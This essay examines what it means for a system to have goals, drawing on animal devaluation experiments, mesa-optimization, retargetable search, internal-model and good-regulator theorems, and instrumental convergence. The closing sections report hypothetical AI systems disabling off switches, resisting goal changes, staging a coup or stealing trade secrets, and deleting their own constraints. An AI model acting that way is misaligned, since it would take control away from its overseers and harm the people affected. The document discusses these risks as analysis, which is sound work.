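If an animal presses less in the devaluation test, it must have represented the outcome, but if it keeps pressing, it may be acting from habit or may still want the food. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, think this ambiguity has affected research on people. In earlier studies, many participants kept pressing a key for a snack they had already eaten their fill of, and some researchers concluded that a single day of training had given them a habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that the participants still wanted the snack, perhaps for later. They ran a similar experiment with 107 students, using money instead of snacks and making the devalued outcome a loss. Most participants behaved in a goal-directed way, whether they had trained for one day or three. Those who kept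 pressing were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions.

### Search with an explicit objective

Neural networks present the animal psychologists' problem again, because nobody writes a network's rules. Training adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well, and its designers may not know whether the result resembles the reflex taxi or the goal-based one. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a definition meant to separate the two: an optimizer is a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. The definition concerns the algorithm a system runs, so the system's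 behaviour cannot settle whether it is an optimizer.

They want a strict definition because training is itself a search for networks that score well on some objective. If the resulting network is also an optimizer, which they call a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below"), there are two objectives, and these may differ. Suppose developers train an agent to run through mazes and reward it for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red. The agent might learn to search for routes to doors or for routes to red things, since either would earn the full reward in training. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects that are not doors, the agent could navigate skilfully to the wrong place. The reward would not correct this, because it plays no part in choosing the agent's actions after training ends.

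The objective that a system merely appears to pursue is much less informative. Hubinger and colleagues point out that one could credit even a bottle cap with the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, which it achieves in every situation. They assume that a system with an internal search will pursue something more coherent, but add in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

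*Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski's reply, argues that the 2019 definition leaves out many powerful systems. Demski calls a process selection if it can try many candidates, get a score for each, and output the best, so that only the final choice counts. A control process gets only one run. A missile, for example, flies a single path, each turn affects which turns are available later, and by the time the outcome is known, it can't be changed. The definition covers selection but excludes anything that controls without searching, such as a plant, even though plants achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings.

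The missile is the hardest case for the definition. It tracks the aircraft with an internal model and represents the aircraft as its target. But if it computes its turns from a formula, as Demski guesses, it has no goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because it never compares alternatives. This conclusion is odd, because the missile will follow the aircraft through every evasive turn.

It does matter, however, whether the missile searches. Engineers worked out its formula in advance to solve one problem, how to collide with a moving object. The formula works for different objects, but only for colliding with them. A missile that had to escort an aircraft home would need a new formula, whereas a system that searched with an accurate enough model of flight would need only a new objective. In this respect the missile is like the reflex taxi, except that the object it pursues can be changed.

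Search does not guarantee effective steering either. A comment on Demski's post points out that a system with a wrong model of the world may search very well for plans that achieve nothing outside the model. Demski similarly distinguishes judging a chess program by the moves it finds within its search from judging it by whether it wins the actual game. The best way anyone knows to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it, so the definition may fit many of the most capable systems even though it is too narrow as a general account of goals. Demski also thinks that the two kinds of system could go wrong differently. A controller without search might cause severe harm, but not by explicitly planning to behave well until it had the chance to do otherwise.

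### A search whose target is an input

If G and f are separate parts of a system, someone could in principle replace G. John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes doing this to AI systems. Researchers would first find the system's own concept of what they want it to aim for, such as what its user intends. Then they would find its search process and rewire it to aim at that concept. The objective that training had produced would no longer matter. The proposal assumes that trained systems contain concepts people can recognise and a general-purpose search process, which takes almost any target as input and returns a plan for reaching it. The researchers would still have to choose the right target, and Wentworth does not consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

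Wentworth's main example of a general-purpose search is a colleague who, within a couple of years, had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, deal with neighbours' complaints at a party, and ship books abroad in time for Christmas. None of these goals was innate, and the same brain handled them all. Wentworth also has a theoretical reason to expect such a search in capable AI systems. A good way to solve a large problem is to divide it into smaller ones and search for a solution to each. The traveller to Lisbon, for example, must find a way to the station, and before that a way to pay for the ticket. Each smaller problem is a new target for the search, so the search must already accept its target as an input. Researchers would need to replace only the outermost target, and the system could still set the intermediate ones.

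Several commenters on the proposal doubted that training would produce a network whose target could be exchanged so easily. No system can compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans, so something has to narrow them down. If a network considers ten plans and picks the best, most of its skill lies in whatever produced those ten. If only the target in the final comparison changes, the network may still be choosing among ten plans that suited the old target.

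The chess program Stockfish illustrates the problem. It searches, but it relies on specialised rules of thumb about which positions lead to a win, and on a table of solved endgames. One commenter imagines asking it to have as many pawns as possible at some point in the game. The search would still run, but the rules of thumb would no longer help and the endgame table would be useless, so Stockfish would probably fail Flint's test of retargetability. Asking it to lose would be an easier change, because its estimate of the chance of winning would still be of some use if reversed.

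Wentworth replies that many useful shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. A program searching for a way through a maze can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a rough guide to which paths to try first. The same method works for any two points in the maze. A system with many such shortcuts, and general methods for making more, could take on a new target without losing much of its skill. One of the critics eventually agreed that a trained system could be built this way, but still expected real ones to be tuned more closely to their training tasks and to rely less on search.

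Another participant thought that very specialised systems would not be general enough to pose much of the risk. Wentworth also suggests that a system without a retargetable search might be less dangerous. He concedes that most people act from habit most of the time, and that when pressed they are often unsure what to aim their search at. The rats that had already received 500 rewards similarly acted from habit. The dispute is therefore largely about how much behaviour comes from retargetable search, which only experiments on trained networks can settle.

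### Whether different effects would have led to different actions

*Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, proposes testing whether a system would have acted differently if its actions had had different effects. The test does not check whether the system searches or stores a target. A thermostat fails this test by itself, but passes when considered together with a designer who knew what it would switch on.

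Whether the designer and thermostat adapt as a pair depends on timing. If the designer retired years ago and someone replaces the heater with a cooler today, neither will adapt, and the thermostat will chill a room that is already cold. But the householder might adapt. The slides by Dubberly Design Office show the user as a second loop around the thermostat, watching the temperature and adjusting the setpoint, and a user who noticed the room getting colder could call an electrician.

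Animal psychologists have a similar test. Nelson describes a 1998 experiment in which Dickinson and others trained rats to press two levers for food pellets. The rats then also began to receive sugar water about every 30 seconds without pressing, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. Both levers still produced pellets. Rats that had earned 120 pellets from each lever during training began to press the lever that delayed the sugar water less often. Rats that had earned 360 from each did not distinguish between the levers. This procedure changes what an action brings about, whereas spoiling the food changes how good the outcome is. A rat that presses to get the outcome should respond to both changes, and in these experiments the rats with less training did.

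The causal test and the view that a goal is a represented target classify some systems differently. Ashby's homeostat appears to pass the test, because it finds new settings when an experimenter reverses one of its connections, yet it doesn't choose between settings by consulting a represented outcome. The goal-based taxi does represent its target, but it fails the test if nobody updates its model. With its steering reversed, it would still predict that a left turn takes it left, and would drive away from the address.

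Someone who thinks that goals require representation could reply that the homeostat adapts only after something has gone wrong, and then only by blind trial and error, whereas a taxi that has information about the rain can brake earlier the first time it needs to. To separate these cases, the test would have to specify what the system could have learned before it acted, and whether something had to go wrong before it adapted. Passing that stricter test would be good evidence that the system uses a model of its own actions, though the designer might still have supplied the model.

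### Goals that a system produces for itself

So far it has not mattered who set the taxi's destination, but *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026), a theory of agency in living things, makes the origin of a system's purpose central. López-Díaz and Gershenson observe that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all keep returning to a stable state. If that were enough for agency, the word would no longer distinguish standards that a system generates from functions that an outsider gives it. People give a thermostat its function. In an organism, by contrast, the parts help maintain the whole that produces them, as enzymes do in a cell. This organisation determines what counts as success or failure for the cell, whether or not anyone takes an interest in cells.

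López-Díaz and Gershenson use "goal-directedness" for activity that favours a system's continued viability. Agency, in their account, also requires the system to anticipate possible futures and adjust its dealings with its surroundings accordingly, through an organisation that it maintains itself. They place open-endedness beyond agency, as a system's ability to remake the standards that define its future viability.

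By this standard, the goal-based taxi does no better than the reflex taxi, because the passenger supplies the destination in both cases. Having a target that is easy to exchange even counts against a system. Wentworth's ideal search would have no goal until somebody gave it one, and that goal would still be the other person's.

The rat experiments suggest that this opposition is too sharp. A rat's disgust at food that has made it ill is a good example of a standard that comes from the animal itself, since rats that kept eating poison would die. The rat already had the tendency to avoid such food, but the experimenters chose which food it would avoid by giving it an injection. A goal can therefore arise from a system's own upkeep and still be open to change by others. López-Díaz and Gershenson call internal origin one diagnostic among several, and say that it does not by itself separate every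 organism from every possible machine.

The origin of a goal is also a poor guide to how effectively a system will pursue it. A missile closes in on an aircraft just as reliably when a launch crew chose the target, and a colleague who has agreed to ship the books by Christmas may work harder at that than at any goal he set himself.

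## What a model inside a regulator shows about its goals

A missile that estimates where an aircraft is heading contains a model of the aircraft, and a good heating controller contains a much smaller model. Control theorists and AI researchers have proved several theorems to the effect that a system which succeeds at some task must model the world in which it performs the task. Whether these theorems also support conclusions about goals depends on what they assume, even though a model seems pointless in a system that isn't pursuing anything. The example of a single heated room is enough to show most of this.

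### A heater with a memory

Let T be the temperature of the room in degrees Celsius, T_out the temperature outside, and u the strength of the heater, measured by how many degrees it would warm the room in an hour if no heat escaped. The room obeys

dT/dt = −0.1(T − T_out) + u

The left-hand side is the rate at which the room's temperature changes. The room loses a tenth of a degree an hour for every degree it is warmer than the air outside, and the heater adds u degrees an hour. The setpoint is 20 degrees and the outside temperature is 0. The heater can run at any strength, unlike the on-off furnace of an ordinary thermostat.

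The simplest controller heats in proportion to the error: u = 0.4(20 − T). The room settles at 16 degrees, where the error is 4 and the heater supplies 1.6, exactly the heat the room loses. This controller cannot hold the room at 20, because with no error the heater would be off. Making it ten times as sensitive only brings the room to 19.5. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, dates the mathematical understanding of this problem to work at the Bell Telephone Laboratories by the 1930s. Feedback alone can shrink the final error only if the controller reacts very strongly to small errors.

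The remedy is to give the controller a memory. Let z be a stored number that grows at the rate 0.04(20 − T), and let the heater run at u = 0.4(20 − T) + z. Engineers call z the integral term because it adds up the error over time, and they call the part that stores it an integrator. Since z grows when the room is too cold and shrinks when it is too warm, it can settle only when the room is at exactly 20 degrees. The error is then zero, so z has to supply all the heating. When it is 0 degrees outside, z must equal 2, the heat that a room at 20 degrees loses. If the temperature outside drops to −10, the room cools and z climbs until it reaches 3 and the room is back at 20.

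The controller has no outdoor thermometer and no information about how well the house is insulated. Yet its stored number always settles at 0.1(20 − T_out), the heat being lost, which differs for every outdoor temperature. The stored number is therefore an internal model of the disturbance, though a very limited one. It doesn't represent the insulation separately from the heat loss, so it can't be used to work out how fast the room would cool if the heater broke, which would take a world model.

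Suppose the householder turns the dial to 23. The integrator and both gains stay as they were, and z settles at 2.3, because a warmer room loses more heat. It would also have settled at 2.3 if the dial had stayed at 20 and the outside temperature had fallen to −3, so someone who read only the stored number couldn't tell which had happened. The setpoint enters the controller only in the subtraction that produces the error, and the parts that do the modelling work the same way whatever the setpoint is.

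### What the integrator cannot follow

The integrator copes with any disturbance that stays constant for long enough, but does badly with one that keeps changing. If the setpoint rises by 1 degree an hour, as it might in a greenhouse or a kiln, the heater's output has to rise by 0.1 an hour to keep up, because each extra degree increases the heat loss by 0.1. The integrator can supply that steady increase only while there is an error. For z to grow by 0.1 an hour at a gain of 0.04, the error has to be 2.5 degrees, so the room stays 2.5 degrees behind the setpoint for as long as the rise continues. A second integrator, which adds up the contents of the first, would close the gap.

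A daily cycle causes a different kind of error. If the temperature outside swings between −5 and 5 every 24 hours, the room swings by almost 1 degree either side of 20. The integral term centres the swings on the right temperature, but it makes them slightly larger than they would be under proportional control alone, because the stored number always lags behind the weather.

The controller needs an oscillator, for example two stored numbers that make each other rise and fall, as a pendulum's position and speed do, but with a period of 24 hours. The error adjusts the size and timing of the oscillation until the heater works hardest when the night is coldest. The room's temperature then stops swinging, the error disappears, and the oscillator keeps running without it. The same oscillator would help little against a disturbance that repeated every ten hours.

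These cases follow the internal model principle, a general rule that Francis and Wonham proved for linear systems in the 1970s. In a linear system, such as the room, effects are proportional to their causes and add together. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises the rule as requiring integrators for steps (jumps to a new constant level) and oscillators for sinusoids (smooth cycles). In each case the controller contains a copy of the process that generates the signal. For a constant temperature, that process keeps a value the same, as an integrator does when it receives no error.

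The rule applies only if perfect regulation has to hold when the plant changes. A designer who knew that it was always 0 outside could leave out the integrator and add 2 to the proportional controller's output. The room would settle at exactly 20. But if someone left a window ajar, so that the room lost 0.12 instead of 0.1 for each degree of difference, it would settle at 19.2. With an integrator, z would rise to 2.4 and the room would return to 20. The designer of the simpler controller did the modelling in advance, for one set of conditions, much as the designer of a reflex taxi works out every turn beforehand.

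### The principle without equations

Few interesting systems are linear, so Wonham's paper proves a version that needs only sets and functions. It treats the outside process, the controller and the plant as one system that moves step by step through a finite number of states under a fixed rule. Some of these states count as good, usually those in which the error is zero.

The theorem has four conditions. First, wherever the whole system starts, the state of the outside process must eventually determine the state of everything else. Second, once this happens, the system must stay in good states. Third, while the system is in a good state, the controller must be autonomous, meaning that its next state depends only on its present one. This is natural for a controller that responds only to errors, because a good state has none. Fourth, detectability requires that someone who watched the controller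 for long enough could tell which state the outside process had been in.

If all these conditions hold, the controller has a separate state for each state of the outside process and moves through its states in the same order. This is because if two different process states went with the same controller state, the controller, running by itself, would behave the same way from then on in both cases. Watching it could then never tell the two cases apart, which contradicts detectability.

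The heated room meets the conditions in the limit, as its error approaches zero. When the room is at 20 degrees, the error is zero, so the integrator's value z stays constant, as does the outside temperature. Each outside temperature corresponds to a different value of z.

The proof is short, which suggests that the conditions already contain most of the conclusion. One condition is that the controller is autonomous, and Wonham makes it less arbitrary by deriving it from the requirement that regulation keep working under a sufficiently rich range of changes in the outside process and the plant. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, still think autonomy is a strong assumption. If gusts of wind keep disturbing the room and the householder is content with anything between 19 and 21 degrees, the controller must keep reacting to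 the gusts to hold the room in that range. It regulates well but is never autonomous, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Baltieri and colleagues also find it hard to justify the assumption that the outside process fixes the state of everything else. Without it, they can still prove that the controller models the whole system, including the plant and the controller itself. This weaker conclusion fits the heated room fairly well, because heat loss depends on the house and the dial as well as the weather.

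Even where the conditions hold, the model covers only the good states. The theorem does not require the controller to represent anything about a room at 12 degrees, though predicting the effects of its actions matters most there. The theorem also treats everything as deterministic, and a controller running by itself could not stay synchronized with partly random weather. The conditions also do not require the controller to affect the outside process or the plant at all.

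### A rock that keeps time with the waves

In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, the philosopher Thobani uses that last gap to argue that the principle's idea of a model is far too permissive. One counterexample is a bicycle's suspension. The spring's length corresponds exactly to the height of the ground under the front wheel, and with a suitable choice of terrain and good states, the spring meets all four of Wonham's conditions. But it has the right length only because the ground is pressing on it at that moment, so nobody could remove the spring and use it to predict the height of the ground ahead.

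A defender of the principle could require that the outside process not affect the controller while regulation is perfect. Thobani replies with the example of a radioactive rock on a beach where the waves alternate between high and low. A high first wave throws the rock far up the beach, while a low one drags it down to the seabed. Either way, no later wave moves it. The rock's radioactivity declines predictably and so serves as a clock.

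The rock's location records how the waves began, and its radioactivity shows how much time has passed. Together these determine whether the present wave is high or low. One can therefore sort the rock's states into two groups, one for each kind of wave, and the rock will move between the groups in time with the waves. The rock meets the principle's criteria for containing a model of the waves, even though it doesn't affect them or use the information. The same construction works for anything that contains a clock and a lasting trace of how the outside process started.

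Thobani adds that a person could not use the rock as a model either, because decoding it would require an infinitely long list of its states. That seems too strong for waves that alternate, since knowing whether the number of waves so far was odd or even would be enough. The better objection is that the rock makes no use of the correspondence. Thobani suggests that a genuine model must make predictions that an agent or controller can use to guide its actions, and perhaps must also be able to run for a while without new information.

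The integrator in the heated room does much better than the rock on both counts. Its stored number sets the strength of the heater, so changing the number would change the heating. If the thermometer stuck at 20, the heater would keep supplying the right amount of heat until the weather changed. With a 24-hour oscillator, it would do so through the night as well. The triviality objection is therefore a good reason not to infer a useful model from the theorem alone, but it does not show that the models engineers build into controllers are fictitious.

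### "Every good regulator"

A slightly older result is better known outside control theory. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to show that anyone who designs a regulator must build a model, and so must any brain that regulates its owner's survival. Ashby had also built the homeostat.

In their setup, the actions of the regulator, R, and the state of the rest of the system, S, together determine an outcome, Z. They call regulation successful if the entropy of Z is as low as possible. Entropy measures how much the outcome varies. It is zero if the outcome is always the same, and one bit if there are two equally likely outcomes. The theorem is that the simplest of the most successful regulators chooses its action as a function of the state of the system, so it always does the same thing in the same state.

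The heated room illustrates the proof. With the heater at a constant strength u, the room settles at T_out + 10u. Suppose half of all days are at 0 degrees and half are at 10. A regulator that sets u to 2 on cold days and to 1 on mild ones keeps the room at 20 every day, so the entropy is zero. If it sometimes set u to 1.5 on cold days, the room would sometimes be at 15 and the entropy would rise. In general, when a regulator's random choices affect the outcome, it could lower the entropy by always taking the action that leads to whichever outcome is already more common. The most successful regulators therefore act at random only where it doesn't affect the outcome, and a simpler regulator can do without that randomness.

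This is much less than the title suggests. Conant and Ashby concede that some equally successful regulators are not models, although they call these unnecessarily complex. The "model" is also only a rule that assigns an action to each state, and it may assign the same action to all of them. Thobani imagines a golfer on ground that slopes so steeply towards the hole that the ball goes in whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest regulator fixes the putter at an arbitrary angle, such as 63 degrees. That counts as a function of the hole's position, but it contains no information about the hole. *General agents contain world models* similarly objects that acting deterministically is not meaningful evidence that an agent has a model.

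The word "good" causes the most trouble for anyone interested in goals. Conant and Ashby begin with a set of good outcomes, using the example of a hunter trying to hit a pheasant. They then replace this set with low entropy, which removes the setpoint from the theorem. Thobani points out that a regulator could achieve low entropy by producing the same bad outcome every time. If the heater runs at 1.5 on cold days and 0.5 on mild ones, the room is at 15 degrees every day, and by this standard the regulator is as good as the one that keeps it at 20.

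Conant and Ashby were more interested in regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance than in ones that wait for an error. When a cow stands in a stream of ice-cold air, its skin senses the cold and the temperature in its brain rises without falling first. Conant and Ashby call control by error primitive and inferior. But the integral controller shows that an error-driven system can still work well in the long run, as long as the disturbance is of a kind the system was built to copy.

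The title has had more influence than the proof. Thobani cites a 2013 paper by Seligman and colleagues that uses the theorem to argue that the brain must build and use a model of its environment. Seligman and colleagues mean a model that can simulate possible futures, which a rule that assigns a heater setting to each kind of day cannot do.

### A repair that needs an observer

The most thorough attempt to defend the slogan redefines what it means to have a model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent by its internal states, the action it takes in each one, and how its state changes in response to sensory input. The environment has states too, and the agent may be unable to observe all of them. An observer then chooses a good set, the combinations of agent and environment states that count as success. For a thermostat, these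 might be all the combinations in which the room is between 19 and 25 degrees.

The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of good combinations that the agent and the environment never leave once they are in it. Virgo and colleagues call this a regulating set. The observer can use it to attribute beliefs to the agent. When the agent is in a given state, the observer treats it as believing that the environment is in one of the states paired with that state in the set. For the controller in the heated room, one regulating set contains every combination in which the room is at 20 degrees and the stored number z matches the heat loss. If the thermometer reads 20, the controller "believes" that it is 0 degrees outside when z is 2 and −10 when z is 3.

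Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs attributed in this way always update correctly. After any action and sensor input, the agent's new beliefs still include every possibility that its old beliefs and the new evidence allow, though it may forget some of what it knew. An agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as holding such beliefs and as believing, at every step, that its goal is satisfied. Unlike the internal model principle, this result requires no assumption about the controller's autonomy, and it holds for every good regulator, however complicated.

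The result also holds for a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief attributed to it is always the same, that the door is somewhere in the regulating set. Virgo and colleagues accept this and call the model trivial. Their example at the other extreme is a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects, and whose attributed beliefs would follow the progress of the case. Most systems fall between the two. For instance, an observer could interpret a settled homeostat as believing that its wiring suits the present positions of its switches. Because a model can be trivial, every good regulator can have one, even if some have nothing that people would ordinarily call a model. Unlike Conant and Ashby, Virgo and colleagues do not think that designers must therefore start by building a model.

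The repair restores the set of good outcomes that Conant and Ashby had dropped, but the observer supplies that set. Virgo and colleagues compare this to Dennett's idea of a stance that someone can choose to take towards a system. For a robot, the good set may come from the designer's specification, and for an animal, from a biologist's hypothesis about its evolution. Another observer could take the same heating controller's task to be keeping the room between 15 and 25 degrees, or keeping the pipes from freezing. The theorem would still hold, and the controller would have the same beliefs about the weather.

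### Agents that can pursue many goals

Each regulator so far has had only one task. *General agents contain world models* finds a much more detailed model in agents with a great many tasks. This model is a full set of probabilities for what each action would lead to in each state. The result assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the state and does not act at random.

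The goals are instructions to reach certain states, either at the next time step or eventually. They can come in sequences, and sequences can be joined by "or", so that completing any one is enough. The paper's example is a maintenance robot that must either carry out every step of a repair or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have.

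The proof shows how to extract the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a household robot lives with a heater whose faulty igniter works on 35 per cent of presses. The robot must choose between two tasks. If it starts by raising its left arm, it succeeds if the heater lights at most 6 times in the next 20 presses. If it starts by raising its right arm, it succeeds if the heater lights more than 6 times. The chance of 6 or fewer is 42 per cent, so the right arm is the best choice. If the limit is 7 instead, the chance of 7 or fewer is 60 per cent, so the left arm is best. The robot's choice switches at 7, and 7 out of 20 is 35 per cent. An observer can learn this from the robot's first movement in each case, without looking inside it. Repeating the procedure for every state and action produces a complete model of the environment.

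The estimate will not always be so accurate. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an event with a probability of one half, an agent with a failure rate of 10 per cent reveals the probability to within about 7 percentage points on goals of depth 101, and to within about 2 at depth 1,001. Even an agent that usually fails must have a very accurate model if its failure rate stays below 100 per cent for deep enough goals. The model can still miss rare events. If an event has a probability of 1 per cent, the same agent at depth 101 could be wrong by 1.5 percentage points, so it might treat the event as impossible.

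Agents need a model to plan several steps ahead, but not if they care only about what happens next. The paper also considers agents that are optimal for every goal they can achieve with their next action but may fail at goals that take longer. It proves that no procedure could recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even approximately.

An experiment suggests that the result doesn't depend on perfect consistency. Researchers trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

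Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. The agent may now act at random, provided that its failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that chose between the two tasks by tossing a coin would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and an observer could learn nothing from its choices. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler questions are enough if the agent does not act at random. If an optimal robot would rather bet on the heater failing twice in a row than on its lighting once, but would rather bet on its lighting once than on its failing three times in a row, then the heater must light between 32 and 38 per cent of the time.

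Cifuentes also removes the assumption that the agent can see the state of its environment, but this extension is weaker than it sounds. The goals still refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell. There is also no deadline, so after the first movement the agent can do as well as possible by acting at random until the required events have occurred. It only needs to know which of the two tasks is more likely to succeed. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if speed mattered, and that an agent whose goals concerned only what it could observe would not need to know the underlying world.

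The theorem also does not show how the agent uses its knowledge. *General agents contain world models* states that the model is present in the agent's policy, the rule that assigns an action to each situation and goal, and that the agent need not use it for planning. A large enough lookup table would contain the model too, although nobody could build one without knowing a great deal about the environment. The theorem therefore does not show that the agent meets Thobani's requirement of using its model to make predictions.

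### From a model back to a target

In each of these theorems, someone specifies the target before the proof begins. Baltieri and colleagues include the target states in the definition of a regulation problem, along with the environment and the plant. Virgo and colleagues let an observer choose the good set. The household robot is given one goal as an input and then another. Conant and Ashby do without a set of good outcomes, so their theorem cannot distinguish holding a room at 20 degrees from holding it at 15. The theorems let us infer a model from success at a given target, but none lets us infer the target from the model.

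Even if the theorems had no other problems, proving that a successful regulator must contain a model would not prove that anything containing a model is regulating something, as the rock shows. Even in an actual regulator, the model does not determine the target, since two heating controllers can have identical machinery with one set to 20 and the other to 23.

A simple regulator models only the disturbances that matter to its task, so its model can still help narrow down what that task is. An engineer who found an oscillator with a period of 12.4 hours inside an unfamiliar controller would suspect that it dealt with tides, and might guess that it belonged to a harbour gate. But the engineer could not tell from the oscillator whether the gate was meant to keep the water in the harbour high or low.

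A general world model does not reveal a system's goals. *General agents contain world models* observes that an accurate model can be used to work out a good policy for any well-defined objective, so a system that has one could be pursuing almost any goal, or none. Some researchers consider agents inherently unsafe and have therefore proposed AI systems that are only world models and answer questions without acting.

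Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring an agent's goal, but it needs more than a world model. *General agents contain world models* contrasts it with planning, which derives a policy from the environment and the goal, and with the paper's own theorem, which derives the environment from the policy and the goal. Inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from the environment and the policy, and it can identify the goal completely only if the researcher knows what the agent would do in several different environments. A researcher who finds a world model inside an AI system therefore still has to find out what the system does, including in environments unlike those in which it learned, to determine its goal.

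## Whether a fixed target limits the means a system will use

A system's world model does not reveal its target, but according to a well-known argument, people can still predict some of what a capable system will do, because some means help with almost any target. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom named it instrumental convergence in 2012. A system that has been switched off can no longer pursue its target, whatever the target is, and energy, money, computing power and knowledge are useful for most purposes. A good enough planner would therefore tend to keep itself running and gather resources, and perhaps resist having its goal changed, even if nobody had given it those aims. People who wanted those resources or wanted to switch the system off would be obstacles to its plans.

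Some researchers support the claim with theorems about most possible goals, but the usual examples involve a single modest goal. Stuart Russell imagines a robot whose only job is to fetch coffee. It cannot do this if it is switched off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch. Bostrom describes a system that must make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it still cannot be certain that it counted correctly, so it recounts and inspects them, then builds better instruments for inspection. Each step makes success slightly more likely, and the system has no other use for the materials.

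The coffee and million-paperclip targets are as fixed as a thermostat's setpoint. If the argument about them is correct, giving an AI system a fixed target would not limit what the system does to reach it.

### Agents that can be satisfied

Slime Mold Time Mold's *The Mind in the Wheel* (2025), a series of blog posts that explains psychology in terms of feedback loops, takes the opposite view in its part on artificial intelligence. It argues that the danger comes from building agents to maximise a reward. The worst problem, on this view, is that no amount of reward is enough for such an agent. The agent also usually ends up with a slightly different goal from the one its designers meant, and if it learned its goal in training, they may not find out what it is until too late.

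The post argues that people and animals work differently. They track many errors and try to bring each one to zero, much as in Powers's theory. Someone on a beach in Tahiti with a drink, and with air and water at the right temperature, has little left to correct and mostly stays put. Slime Mold Time Mold recommends building AI the same way. A postal system rewarded for every package delivered would try to deliver as many as possible, by the loosest definition of a package, until it had destroyed all life on earth. One that tried to keep delivery times near zero might stage a coup to stop people from sending packages, but would then go idle.

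The post also considers the objection that an agent of this kind would still gather power for later use. It replies that dogs, mice and squid do not spend their spare time doing so, and that people, who can plan far ahead, often watch television instead. An agent looks for more power only when it has too little to correct its errors.

The postal system has a modest target but reaches it by overthrowing the government, as instrumental convergence would lead one to expect. This example comes from an argument that these agents are safe. The feedback design limits only what the system does after the coup, and it may not do even that. A reader commented under the post that the system might go on to control as much matter as possible so that nobody could ever send a package again. A system also has to keep defending its target for as long as something disturbs it, as a thermostat does all winter.

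Slime Mold Time Mold gives another exception. If a greenhouse AI must keep the number of plants doubling every week, its setpoint never changes, but after ten weeks it needs about a thousand times as many plants as it started with, and within a year more than four quadrillion times as many. The post therefore warns against giving a feedback system control of a rate of growth.

The evidence from animals is hard to interpret. Richard Ngo has pointed out that evolution gave people many useful short-term drives, including one towards power itself, so it is hard to tell how much human power-seeking comes from reasoning about what power is good for. Idleness in animals is ambiguous for the same reason, since a dozing dog may be following an innate drive to save energy, which engineers might have no reason to copy.

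### A threat ten years ahead

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to the whole series in *Re SMTM* (2025) and disagreed with its conclusion about AI. He argues, among other things, that the difference between maximising and minimising is irrelevant, because maximising X is the same as minimising −X or, if X is positive, 1/X. That is true, but it doesn't refute the example of the beach in Tahiti, since an agent can rest only if the quantity it minimises has a lowest value that it can reach. The error in a room's temperature has a lowest value, zero, and a heater can reach it. But −X has no lowest value, and 1/X gets closer to zero as X grows without ever reaching it.

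Byrnes draws a similar distinction elsewhere in the reply, between putting three paperclips in a bin and making as much money as possible. But developers might produce a system with an open-ended goal like the second by accident, and some people will build one on purpose.

The main counterexample is Joe, an ambitious start-up founder. A mob boss has credibly threatened to murder Joe's two children exactly ten years from today. Joe's target is very limited, since he only needs the children to survive that one day, but he will use many means to reach it. He will try to get rich so that he can hire guards, and he will befriend the police chief and local officials. He will also take care to stay alive and learn whatever might be useful. He will even avoid LSD and Buddhist enlightenment, in case they make him more content to leave the world as it is.

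Slime Mold Time Mold could accept most of this, because Joe does not yet have enough power to correct his error. The disagreement is then about how often agents lack that power. An agent that responds only to present errors will often have all the power it needs, but one that cares about the state of the world in ten years will nearly always find something that could still go wrong. More money or friends would usually make that less likely.

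Byrnes notes that people sometimes decline a glass of water to avoid needing a toilet later, even though the bladder has no error to correct yet. Byrnes thinks a feedback loop in the brain can act in two ways. It can trigger an innate reflex, such as relaxing the bladder wall. It can also make a full bladder unpleasant and relief pleasant, so that the person uses what they have learned about the world to find a toilet or avoid needing one. The reflex and the planning serve the same bodily need, but only planning could lead someone to means as indirect as befriending a police chief.

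Byrnes grants that people rarely go to such lengths, partly because they want to follow norms and partly out of laziness. A lazy AI asked to improve a solar cell might run some simulations, use its existing laboratory, and submit a decent design, while a tireless one might steal trade secrets and prevent people from turning it off, to gain more time for experiments. Byrnes sees two problems with relying on laziness. The first is that a competitor will build the tireless system because it earns more. The second is that the lazy system might delete the lazy part of its own code, or start a copy without it, since this takes little effort and gives slightly better results.

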